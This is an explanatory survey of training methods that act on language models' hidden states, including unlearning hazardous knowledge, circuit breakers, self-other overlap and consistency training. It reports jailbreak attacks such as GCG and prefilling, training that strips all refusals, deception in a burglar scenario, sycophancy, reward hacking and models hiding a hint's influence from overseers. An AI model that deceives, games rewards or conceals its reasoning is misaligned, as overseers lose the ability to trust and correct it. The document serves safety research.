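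On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 30.4% to 52.1% and Mistral-7B's from 40.5% to 60.1%. These scores can't be compared with LoRRA's, because Zhang and colleagues had the model write out its choice, whereas the LoRRA test compared the probabilities of the options. Training toward untruthful answers lowered Llama-2-7B's score to 11.8%. This is below the 22.6% expected from random guessing, so the model was still using information about which answer was right in order to avoid it.

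The same procedure can strengthen or remove a model's refusals, depending on which group of prompts is the target. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut refusals of malicious requests from 100% to 0.5%. When used to strengthen refusals, it raised them from 51.3% to 89.7% under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request that makes the model comply. The paper reports inconsistent results for a second model, Vicuna-7B. Refusals under GCG rose from 3.5% to 32.3% according to its results table, but to 71.2% according to its text.

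### Toward a random vector

All the methods so far need examples of the behaviour that the model should adopt, but making a model fail on a topic doesn't require them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They wrote WMDP, a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to lower a model's score on it.

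RMU draws one random vector u of length 1 before training and never changes it. The loss is

L = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² over harmless text

Here c sets the length of the target and α sets the weight of the retain loss. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 20, the target is (16, 12) for every token of hazardous text, including one whose state was (3, 4). Li and colleagues chose a large c because long hidden states in early layers seemed hard for later layers to process.

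Li and colleagues measured the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to train larger models. The hazardous text was biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub, and updates alternated between the two subjects. The training data did not include the benchmark questions. The harmless text was Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain loss, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the hazardous material tended to restore the hazardous knowledge.

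This table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU, where guessing scores 25%:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB kept MMLU accuracy highest of the three, but still lowered it to 51.2% and left biology accuracy at 43.8%.

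The overall MMLU score doesn't reflect a sharp drop in accuracy on the virology and computer security questions, including those on introductory material. Accuracy on college biology and college computer science changed little. The retain loss used Wikipedia, so it provided no signal for separating ordinary virology from dangerous virology.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models still contained the knowledge. Linear probes fitted to these models did only slightly better than chance. The GCG attack made the original Yi-34B answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned version produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. They tried the attack on only one question from each subject.

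#### Why a random target works

Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer an explanation. Suppose training succeeds, so that every token of hazardous text has the state c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let g be the function that the later layers compute and W the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The scores are then approximately

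W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g at c·u. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt and the second is noise, so the scores no longer depend on the question. The model has little basis for preferring the right answer and its confidence falls. This also suggests why GCG struggled. The attack uses gradients to find out which tokens to change, and if the hidden state barely depends on the prompt, the gradients contain little information.

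Huu-Tien and colleagues also found that the forget loss fails to converge when the hidden states on hazardous text are longer than c. Hidden states generally get longer with depth as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a value of c that works in an early layer can be too small in a middle or late one. Later layers are also less sensitive to noise, so they need a larger change for the same disruption. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, sets c according to the length of the hidden states and works at most layers.

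Giving all hazardous tokens the same target can also make the unlearned model less robust. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the hazardous text can make the model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question, even without an attacker. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model, and proposes adding random noise during training as a remedy.

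#### RMU in 2025 and 2026

RMU is still a common baseline. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on RMU and Adaptive RMU and uses them as its main baselines. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) instead uses RMU to make models uncertain on purpose, which is consistent with the finding that RMU lowers models' confidence.

Newer methods mostly try to be more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing hidden states without regard to which features they contain, since knowledge to keep and to remove can share the same directions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compared RMU with UUE, a projection-based unlearning method, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat. UUE left both models with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores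 than RMU did.

### Away from the original state

Circuit breakers extend RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, and an attack that gets past the refusal finds the rest of the model intact. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead trained on the hidden states that occur while a model processes or writes harmful text. They call their loss representation rerouting:

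L = c_s · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c_r · ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

Because of the maximum with zero, the loss stops pushing h away from h₀ once the angle between them is 90° or more. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight c_s = α(1 − t/2T), which falls from α to α/2 over training, and the retain loss has weight c_r = αt/2T, which rises from 0 to α/2.

When h₀ is (3, 4), the rerouting term is zero at any state (a, b) with 3a + 4b ≤ 0, including (4, −3), (−4, 3), (−3, −4) and (400, −300). The term doesn't push h toward any particular one of them. At the start of training, h equals h₀, so the cosine is at its maximum of 1, where the slope is zero, and the term gives no direction to move in. Small numerical differences presumably determine which way the states first move.

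Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with LoRA adapters in every layer up to 20. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one GPU. An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and requests that only sound dangerous. For Llama-3, it also included examples of proper refusals.

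Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, and a refusal doesn't produce the hidden states that the loss should change. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. Adding these examples lowered the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3 from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving proper refusals out of the harmless set cut the rate further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 8.0 to 7.7.

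They then tested the models on HarmBench, with and without attacks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. A prefilling attack writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue, and a representation attack steers the model away from refusal.

| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
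| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Representation attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The adversarially trained model, which had been trained against GCG, did slightly better than rerouting on that attack but much worse on the other two. Rerouting used no attacks in training, so its protection didn't depend on having seen a particular one, but models trained on one category of harm were best protected against that category and similar ones. Rerouting also raised Llama-3's refusal rate on a sample of harmless requests from real conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%. In later tests, circuit breakers were less robust than these first results suggested.

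A monitor trained on the same data did almost as well as rerouting. Zou and colleagues fitted probes to the unmodified model's hidden states and stopped any answer that a probe flagged. They set the threshold to give about as many false alarms as rerouting. Averaged over five settings, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 9.0% of the time with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the real gap is probably larger.

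#### Comparing the targets directly

Zou and colleagues also tried random targets with the circuit-breaker data. In Llama-3, the RMU loss failed to converge. This fits Huu-Tien and colleagues' finding about long hidden states, since the loss used a target of length 1 and included layer 20. In Mistral, the RMU loss converged and cut attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5.

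Another variant drew a new random vector at every step. It worked in Llama-3 when all the entries were positive, although attack success was 9.7% instead of 2.5%, and failed when the entries were centred on zero. A likely reason is that random positive vectors point in similar directions. If each entry is uniform between 0 and 1, the average product of two entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so two vectors with many entries have a cosine of about 0.75. They all point roughly the same way as the vector with equal entries, and training can move the states toward that vector. Vectors centred on zero average to zero, so the target pulls the states a different way at each step. RMU's u also has positive entries, so "random direction" overstates how arbitrary its target is.

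### What each loss leaves unconstrained

For the state (3, 4), with the example values used above, the losses compare as follows:

| Method | Where the main loss is lowest | What limits other changes |
|---|---|---|
| LoRRA | At one point, (5, 4) | The original state is part of the target |
| Representation tuning | Anywhere on the line (k, 0) with k > 0 | A token loss on answers |
| Adversarial representation engineering | Wherever the current discriminator is most confident | No separate term |
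| RMU | At (16, 12), the same point for all hazardous tokens | A distance loss on Wikipedia text |
| Representation rerouting | Anywhere with 3a + 4b ≤ 0, half of the plane | A distance loss on harmless conversations |

A real hidden state has thousands of entries, so the half-space that satisfies representation rerouting is enormous. The rerouting term also doesn't limit the state's length, and Zou and colleagues often saw rerouted states become much longer. On harmful prompts, the rerouted models typically switch to meaningless text, which is good enough because the aim is only to prevent the harmful answer.

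LoRRA and representation tuning need a causal direction, because they have to produce a coherent answer that is also more honest. RMU and representation rerouting can work without one, because almost any large displacement will disrupt the layers above, but they have to be selective about which hidden states they displace. Most of their failures are failures of selectivity, such as the lost accuracy on virology questions and the harmless prompt disrupted by a single token.

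RMU and representation rerouting also leave the upper layers unchanged. RMU trains three layers, and the circuit-breaker adapters stop at layer 20 of 32. If some input, or a little further training, returns the hidden states at the last trained layer to their original values, the model will give its original answer. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, because it trains only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

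## What does training two hidden states to match achieve?

Instead of training a hidden state along a direction, researchers can train it to match the model's own hidden state on another prompt. They run the model on two prompts, a and b, and reduce

L = ‖h(a) − h(b)‖²

Training two hidden states to match uses a pair of prompts instead of a concept direction. Suppose prompt b contains a question, and prompt a contains the same question plus an answer suggested by the user. Then h(a) − h(b) contains everything the suggestion changed in the hidden state, including changes that no probe would find. A matching loss reduces all of these changes, wanted or not, and doesn't specify what value the two states should share.

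### Collapse to one point

Suppose prompts a and b have hidden states h(a) = (3, 4) and h(b) = (1, 0), so the squared distance between them is 4 + 16 = 20. Training can reduce this distance to zero by moving both states to (2, 2) or by moving both to (0, 0). It can also give every prompt the same hidden state, which is called representational collapse. Collapse gives zero loss on any pair of prompts but destroys the information that later layers need.

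Partial collapse lowers the loss too. Halving both states gives (1.5, 2) and (0.5, 0), which cuts the loss, their squared distance, from 20 to 5. The cosine is still 0.6, and the states are as different as before relative to their size.

One remedy for collapse is to freeze one side of each pair. Each target tᵢ = h₀(bᵢ) is computed with the original model, and only h(aᵢ) is trained towards it. If every h(aᵢ) collapses to a single point c, the loss is the average of ‖c − tᵢ‖². This is smallest when c is the mean of the targets, where it equals their variance, so the loss can't reach zero under collapse unless all the targets are identical. The other remedy is to add a loss that collapse would increase, such as a retain loss or a loss on the task.

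### Self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio hypothesize that a model will deceive less if it represents itself and others more similarly. They drew their pair of prompts from empathy research. Brain responses to one's own distress and to another person's partly overlap, and neuroscientists have found more overlap in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

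The training data are pairs of unfinished prompts. In one pair, the self-referring prompt gives "you" the goal of stealing an item and breaks off after "If you needed to suggest one room to yourself". The other-referring prompt gives Bob the goal and replaces "yourself" with "Bob". The pairs come from three templates filled in with different items, and none includes an answer.

The loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared distance divided by the number of entries:

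L = MSE(A_self, A_other)

A_self and A_other are the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream at layer 19 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, layer 20 in Gemma-2-27B-it and layer 57 in CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1. Training updated LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of attention. Training all three models with five random seeds each took about 65 minutes on a single GPU.

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one, which both the model and Bob want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and naming the cheap object's room counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues also tried seven rewordings, which changed Bob's name, replaced stealing with wanting, or rephrased the question, and two new stories about a treasure hunt and an escape room. All rows except the last give the percentage of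 deceptive answers:

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar scenario | 73.6 → 17.2 | 100 → 9.3 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Average of seven rewordings | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Asking the untrained models to be honest made almost no difference (73.2%, 100% and 100% in the burglar scenario). In the two larger models, the new behaviour carried over to both new stories, though their MT-Bench scores fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points. In Mistral, it carried over only partly to the escape room and not at all to the treasure hunt.

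It is less clear that overlap caused the change. Carauleanu and colleagues measured the distance on 52 other pairs of prompts, averaged over the MLP layers. It fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma, even though Gemma's deceptive answers had fallen by 90 points. They then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.67. This is weaker evidence because they chose the attention layers after finding no change in the MLP layers.

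Even the drop in CalmeRys is ambiguous, since shrinking all the vectors by 27% would produce the same drop. The adapters could shrink them, because they change the value matrices, which help set the length of the attention output.

### Honesty, or the room with the valuable object?

In all these deception scenarios, the honest answer is the room with the valuable object (or the key, in the escape room). That is also the natural way to finish the self-referring prompt, since a thief would send himself to what he wants to steal. So the models may have learned from the loss to name the valuable object's room regardless of who asks. A model that did this would never give a deceptive answer in these tests.

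A better test would make the room with the cheap object the honest answer, for instance by having Bob look for the pencil sharpener, but none of the scenarios does this. In one sample answer after training, the model correctly directs Bob to the dining room, then adds, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others," although nothing in the prompt suggests a decoy. Here, training seems to have changed the model's choice of room more than its attitude.

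A second objection is that models need the distinction between self and other. If a user wants coffee, an assistant should bring the user one, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge this common concern and reply that they trained on a single layer with task-specific prompts, which should leave useful distinctions intact. They also expect larger experiments with language models to add a term that protects capabilities.

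Their evidence comes from a scenario in which the model and Bob have seen the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95.2% of the time. So the models hadn't merged Bob's knowledge with their own, at least when the prompt described what Bob had seen. But the coffee example is about what each party wants, which the scenario doesn't test. Keeping those wants separate would matter more for an extension that Carauleanu and colleagues suggest, which would match hidden states on inputs about the AI's preferences and the user's.

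#### The reinforcement-learning test

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the idea on two simulated agents that move around a plane with two landmarks, one real goal and one fake. Only the blue agent knows which is which, so the red agent follows it, and gets stuck if it reaches the fake landmark. The researchers first trained a deceptive blue agent, which earned reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark, and an honest one, which had no such incentive.

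They then fine-tuned the deceptive agent for 10,000 episodes while still rewarding deception. For the "self" state they used moments when red was out of sight. For the "other" state they edited the same observation to put red in view. The loss was

L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v, v₀)

where v is the agent's velocity and v₀ is the velocity that the original deceptive agent would choose for the same observation. The second term protects capability and makes collapse costly, since an agent with one hidden state for every observation could only ever move one way.

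The fine-tuned agent behaved much more like the honest agent than the deceptive one, even though the reward favoured deception. But the two observations differ only in whether red is visible, so the loss trains the agent to ignore red, and an agent that ignores red can't lure it anywhere. Honesty and obliviousness therefore look the same in this environment, which is the confusion described in the coffee objection.

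No independent replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the case for self-other overlap rests on these experiments. Other groups have studied matching losses that use different pairs of prompts.

### Matching a plain prompt and a loaded one

A model may answer a question correctly and then change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone wraps the same request in a role-play. In both cases the model behaves well on the plain prompt, so its hidden states there can serve as targets for its hidden states on the altered prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this activation consistency training (ACT) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

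They began by checking whether matching hidden states would help at all. They ran Gemma 2 2B on questions with a suggested wrong answer and overwrote its hidden states with those from the plain question, at every layer and every token of the prompt. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer gave only 65%, so they trained on all layers. The loss is

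L = average of ‖h(loaded prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over the layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the user's opinion comes first, these tokens include the whole question. Irpan and colleagues had tried matching at all token positions, but training became unstable. Because h₀ comes from the frozen original model, each prompt has its own fixed target, and collapse doesn't pay.

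After training, the 2B model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, an improvement about 40% as large as the one from overwriting. The two procedures aren't quite equivalent, because overwriting also replaced the hidden states at the tokens of the user's suggestion. ACT doesn't target those tokens, so information about the suggestion can still reach later tokens through attention.

#### Hidden states or outputs?

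The obvious alternative is to match outputs. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, records the model's response to the plain prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the loaded one. Irpan and colleagues compared the two on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's fast commercial model at the time. They reduced sycophancy about equally well. On jailbreaks, BCT was far stronger but answered fewer harmless requests that merely look harmful. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent:

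| | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both losses together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

The combination behaved like BCT alone, perhaps because ACT had a very small weight in the total loss (10⁻⁴) and BCT's gradient swamped it.

In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues also tracked each method's loss while training with the other. BCT made the model less sycophantic, but its hidden states on the two prompts moved further apart. ACT brought the states closer together but barely lowered BCT's loss. So a model can learn to ignore a user's opinion without its hidden states moving closer together. Anyone who used the distance between them to monitor BCT would have concluded that training was making the model worse.

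Irpan and colleagues expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to clearly beat BCT, but neither happened. They consider BCT easier to use in production because it doesn't need access to hidden states. ACT's main advantage is that it had fewer side effects on harmless requests.

#### When the target is wrong

A frozen target rules out collapse, but it also preserves whatever the model already does on plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided preserving unsafe behavior by keeping only prompts that the model had originally handled safely. To test what happens when the model already misbehaves, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to show a specific fault, then applied ACT, with 20 runs per fault.

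ACT cut reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. It also cut emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow kind of bad data, by 17.2 points. But sycophancy rose by 18.8 points, with increases in 90% of runs. Africa and Mani point out that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers on the plain prompts too, so the training target already contained the fault. BCT showed the same pattern, but its rise in sycophancy was smaller and less reliable.

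Matching can also make a model less likely to mention in its reasoning that a user's hint influenced its answer, which is useful for a human overseer to know. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where a hint had switched the model's answer to the suggested one. After BCT, the two models they tested mentioned the hint much less often, even though it was still affecting their answers. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model picks the suggested answer with and without the hint, and it mostly preserved these mentions.

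Imran and colleagues argue that ACT has the same flaw, because it matches the whole hidden state and not just the part that affects the answer. They didn't test this. ACT's loss applies only to the prompt, so the effect could well be weaker than with BCT.

### Aligning correct answers in reinforcement learning

Matching can also improve a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each correct solution earns the same reward, regardless of the hidden states that produced it. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that pulls the hidden states of the correct solutions together.

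They first measured how similar these states already were. At the last layer, the average cosine between two correct solutions to the same problem was about 0.4 during the reasoning and above 0.9 in the final answer. At the token just before the marker that opens the final answer, it was about 0.84. They chose this token because the states there are close but not yet identical, which leaves the loss something to do. The full loss is

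L = L_DAPO + λ · (1 − average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ))

where the average runs over all pairs of correct solutions to one problem, λ is 0.001, and L_DAPO is the loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Problems with fewer than two correct solutions don't contribute to the added term.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way and report accuracy in percent, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks:

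| | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.8 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 |

On one competition problem, 26 of 32 sampled solutions were correct with alignment, compared with 11 of 32 without it.

The gain depends on getting several settings right at once. On four of the benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 41.7% with DAPO alone and 49.7% with alignment. Moving the alignment loss from layer 36, the last, to layer 32 lowered the 49.7% to 44.2%. Halving λ gave 43.8%, multiplying it by five gave 40.4%, and multiplying it by ten made training diverge. Matching the model's scores for the next token instead of its hidden states barely improved on DAPO alone.

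Wang and colleagues conclude that only alignment gives a consistent improvement, but their own comparison doesn't quite support this. A loss that pushed all solutions apart, the opposite of alignment, beat DAPO on all four benchmarks, by 3.5 points on average. Some of alignment's apparent gain may therefore come from variation between runs or from adding almost any extra loss. But the same settings helped at all three model sizes, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

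Their explanation for why alignment works, that it distils a shared "correct decision" from different lines of reasoning, is harder to accept. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output at a token is used only to predict the next token, which here always belongs to the answer marker. Tokens in the answer get information from earlier tokens through attention, which takes its input from the layers below, so the aligned state can't pass a decision on to the answer. If alignment helps, it must be because its gradient also changes the weights that compute those lower states, but then it is puzzling that applying the loss directly to a lower layer did so little.

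Collapse is a risk here too, because no target is frozen. Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient itself prevents it. For one pair, the gradient of the cosine with respect to hᵢ is

(ĥⱼ − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) · ĥᵢ) / ‖hᵢ‖

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1, and they credit the subtracted term with stopping the states from collapsing to a single point. In fact, that term only makes the gradient perpendicular to hᵢ, so that a small step turns the state without changing its length. The earlier example shows this: the slope of the cosine at (3, 4) was (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with (3, 4) is zero. Nothing in the formula stops the states from turning until they all point the same way, which is where the added loss reaches its minimum.

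Training two hidden states to match is meant to make correct solutions to the same problem converge, but solutions to different problems may converge too. DAPO's loss does little to prevent this directly at the token where the states are matched, because the answer marker comes next whatever the problem. Protection has to come from the other tokens, where the model uses the same weights to compute hidden states but needs to predict different words. A λ of 0.001 keeps the alignment term from overriding that need.

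## Can the shape of a representation alone teach a task?

A matching loss takes its target from the model's own hidden states on another prompt. For the months task, Todd and colleagues instead computed the target from a formula for where the hidden states would be if the model represented every number perfectly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to move its hidden states towards those positions, using a loss that did not score its answers. Writing such a formula requires a fairly detailed account of how the model does the task.

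### How Llama adds months

Llama represents the names of months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it works out which month comes six months after August by ordinary addition rather than by stepping around the circle. At layer 18 it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the hidden state from the August question into an unrelated sum such as "a+b=", the model tended to answer 14. The copy never made it more likely to answer with a month.

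At layer 18, numbers lie on several circles at once, with periods that suit decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 circle separates odd numbers from even ones, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit. In that layer's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

### Building the ideal ring

Two linear probes locate a hidden state on each circle. Todd and colleagues fitted them on addition prompts, one to predict the cosine of an angle and the other its sine. For a number v and a period T, the ideal position is

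u_v = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On the period-5 circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 72°. The number 3 therefore sits at 216°, and 8 sits at 576°, which is one full turn plus 216°. Both have the target (−0.81, −0.59). Other circles tell them apart:

| Period | Angle for 3 | Angle for 8 | Angle for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 216° | 216° | 216° |
| 10 | 108° | 288° | 108° |
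| 20 | 54° | 144° | 54° |

Todd and colleagues used these four periods. No combination of them distinguishes 3 from 23, but three months after January is April and 23 months after January is December. So even a perfect arrangement of these circles doesn't contain enough information to answer every question.

The base model's circles can be rotated, mirrored or off-centre relative to the formula. Training towards the raw formula would waste effort on turning them. Todd and colleagues therefore found the rotation or reflection Q that brings the ideal points closest to the base model's average positions, a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. The target for v is then

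μ_v = c + α·r₀·Q·u_v

where c is the centre of the base model's averages, r₀ is their typical distance from it, and α = 1.45 makes the ring 45% larger. Suppose c = (1, 2), r₀ = 2 and Q is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Q takes (−0.81, −0.59) to (0.59, −0.81), scaling by 2.9 gives (1.7, −2.3), and adding the centre gives a target of (2.7, −0.3) for both 3 and 8. The targets stay fixed throughout training.

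The starting month and the offset (the number of months to add) each have their own set of rings, but their sum has none.

### Averages and spread

The loss has two terms:

L = L_mean + λ·L_spread

L_mean = average over v of ‖μ̂_v − μ_v‖² / r₀²

L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

As before, μ̂_v is the average position of the prompts that share the value v. Here σ is the typical distance of a prompt from its group's average during training, and σ₀ is the same distance in the base model. With τ = 1.25, the second term is zero when the groups are 25% more spread out than in the base model.

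Pulling every prompt to its target would be simpler, but it would also squeeze each group of prompts with the same value to a point. A per-prompt loss, the average squared distance of the prompts from their target, equals the error of the group's average plus the group's spread. For example, if two prompts with the same value are at positions 1 and 3 on a line and their target is at 2, their average is on target, so L_mean is zero. The per-prompt loss is 1, and it reaches zero only if both prompts move to 2.

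This squeezing hurt accuracy. Without the spread term, accuracy was 45.0% with the per-prompt loss and 71.2% with the loss on averages. Adding the spread term raised accuracy with the per-prompt loss to as much as 69.6%. Prompts with the same offset still differ in their starting month, so squeezing them together may erase information that later layers need.

### Month arithmetic

The best geometric run trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter with about 55,000 weights on the MLP at layer 4, and measured the loss at layer 18 on the prompt's last token. Training took 200 steps on questions where the month's number plus the offset is at most 24. The test covered all 1,074 questions with sums up to 96. For comparison, Todd and colleagues trained other adapters, and the whole model, on the correct answers to the same training questions. Accuracy is in percent:

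| | All sums | 2–24 (trained) | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3 | 79.0 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Output loss, same adapter | 54.3 | 100 | 68.2 | 30.7 |
| Output loss, best adapter | 71.9 | 100 | 78.0 | 58.6 |
| Output loss, all weights | 63.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 42.2 |
| Geometric loss, best adapter | 73.3 | 96.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

The network trained on answers made no errors within the trained range but became less accurate further out. The network trained on geometry made a few errors within the range, and its accuracy stayed at about two thirds beyond it.

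The overall scores of 71.9% and 73.3% both come from the best of many settings, so they overstate how well both methods perform. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. Geometric training's advantage on large sums looks more reliable. It did better on sums above 36 in 73 of 85 pairs of runs with the same adapter size and layer, with an average of 47.3% against 35.8%.

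Training with "no supervision on outputs" still requires labels, since the loss needs the month and the offset for every training prompt. Before geometric training, the model already answered every question with a sum up to 12 correctly, so the training repaired and extended an existing skill.

Todd and colleagues also varied the target to find out which parts of it mattered:

| Target for the hidden states | Accuracy (%) |
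|---|---|
| Right rings, with the numbers shuffled | 10.2 |
| Ideal rings in random planes | 28.4 |
| No training | 36.3 |
| The literal numbers, read by linear probes | 45.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5 |
| The base model's own averages, rescaled | 61.9 |
| Ideal rings | 73.3 |

The shuffled target reduced accuracy almost to the 8.3% expected from guessing, so the gain didn't come from adding an arbitrary loss at layer 18. The ideal shape also beat a rescaled copy of the shape the model already had. But the period-2 target alone, which only separates odd from even, reached about 63%. Knowing whether the month and the offset are odd or even narrows the answer to six months at best, so most of the improvement must have come from something the target didn't specify. Adding more than six periods gave worse results than using period 2 alone.

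### Line breaking

In text wrapped to a fixed width, a line ends before the first word that would overflow it. To predict the line breaks, a model has to track how many characters have passed since the last one, even though its input is tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, does this. They found that the hidden states for different character counts lie along curves in a few dimensions.

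Todd and colleagues found a similar curve at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, shaped roughly like a helix. Their ideal position for a count of v characters was

u_v = (cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

so that 155 characters make one full turn. They trained adapters on web pages wrapped to between 20 and 150 characters and tested them on widths up to 300. The error is the number of characters by which the model's first line break misses the right place.

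| | Mean error (characters) | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.5 | 0.69 | 65.4 |
| Output loss | 4.6 | 0.73 | 64.9 |
| Geometric loss | 7.3 | 0.93 | 62.5 |

R² is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the helix accounts for, measured on counts from 20 to 150. Output training cut the error by two thirds but barely changed R². Geometric training brought the hidden states much closer to the helix but cut the error by less than half. The gap in error between the two methods was largest when the model had seen only a few earlier lines, and was about 0.4 characters when it had seen five or more.

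The exact shape mattered less than it did for months. Training a linear probe's output to equal the character count reduced the error to 7.9, close to the helix's 7.3. Even a helix in three random directions reduced it to 10.6, almost half of the full gain. Geometric training on this task also lowered scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 3 points each. Neither score changed much in the months task.

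### Copying the corrected coordinates

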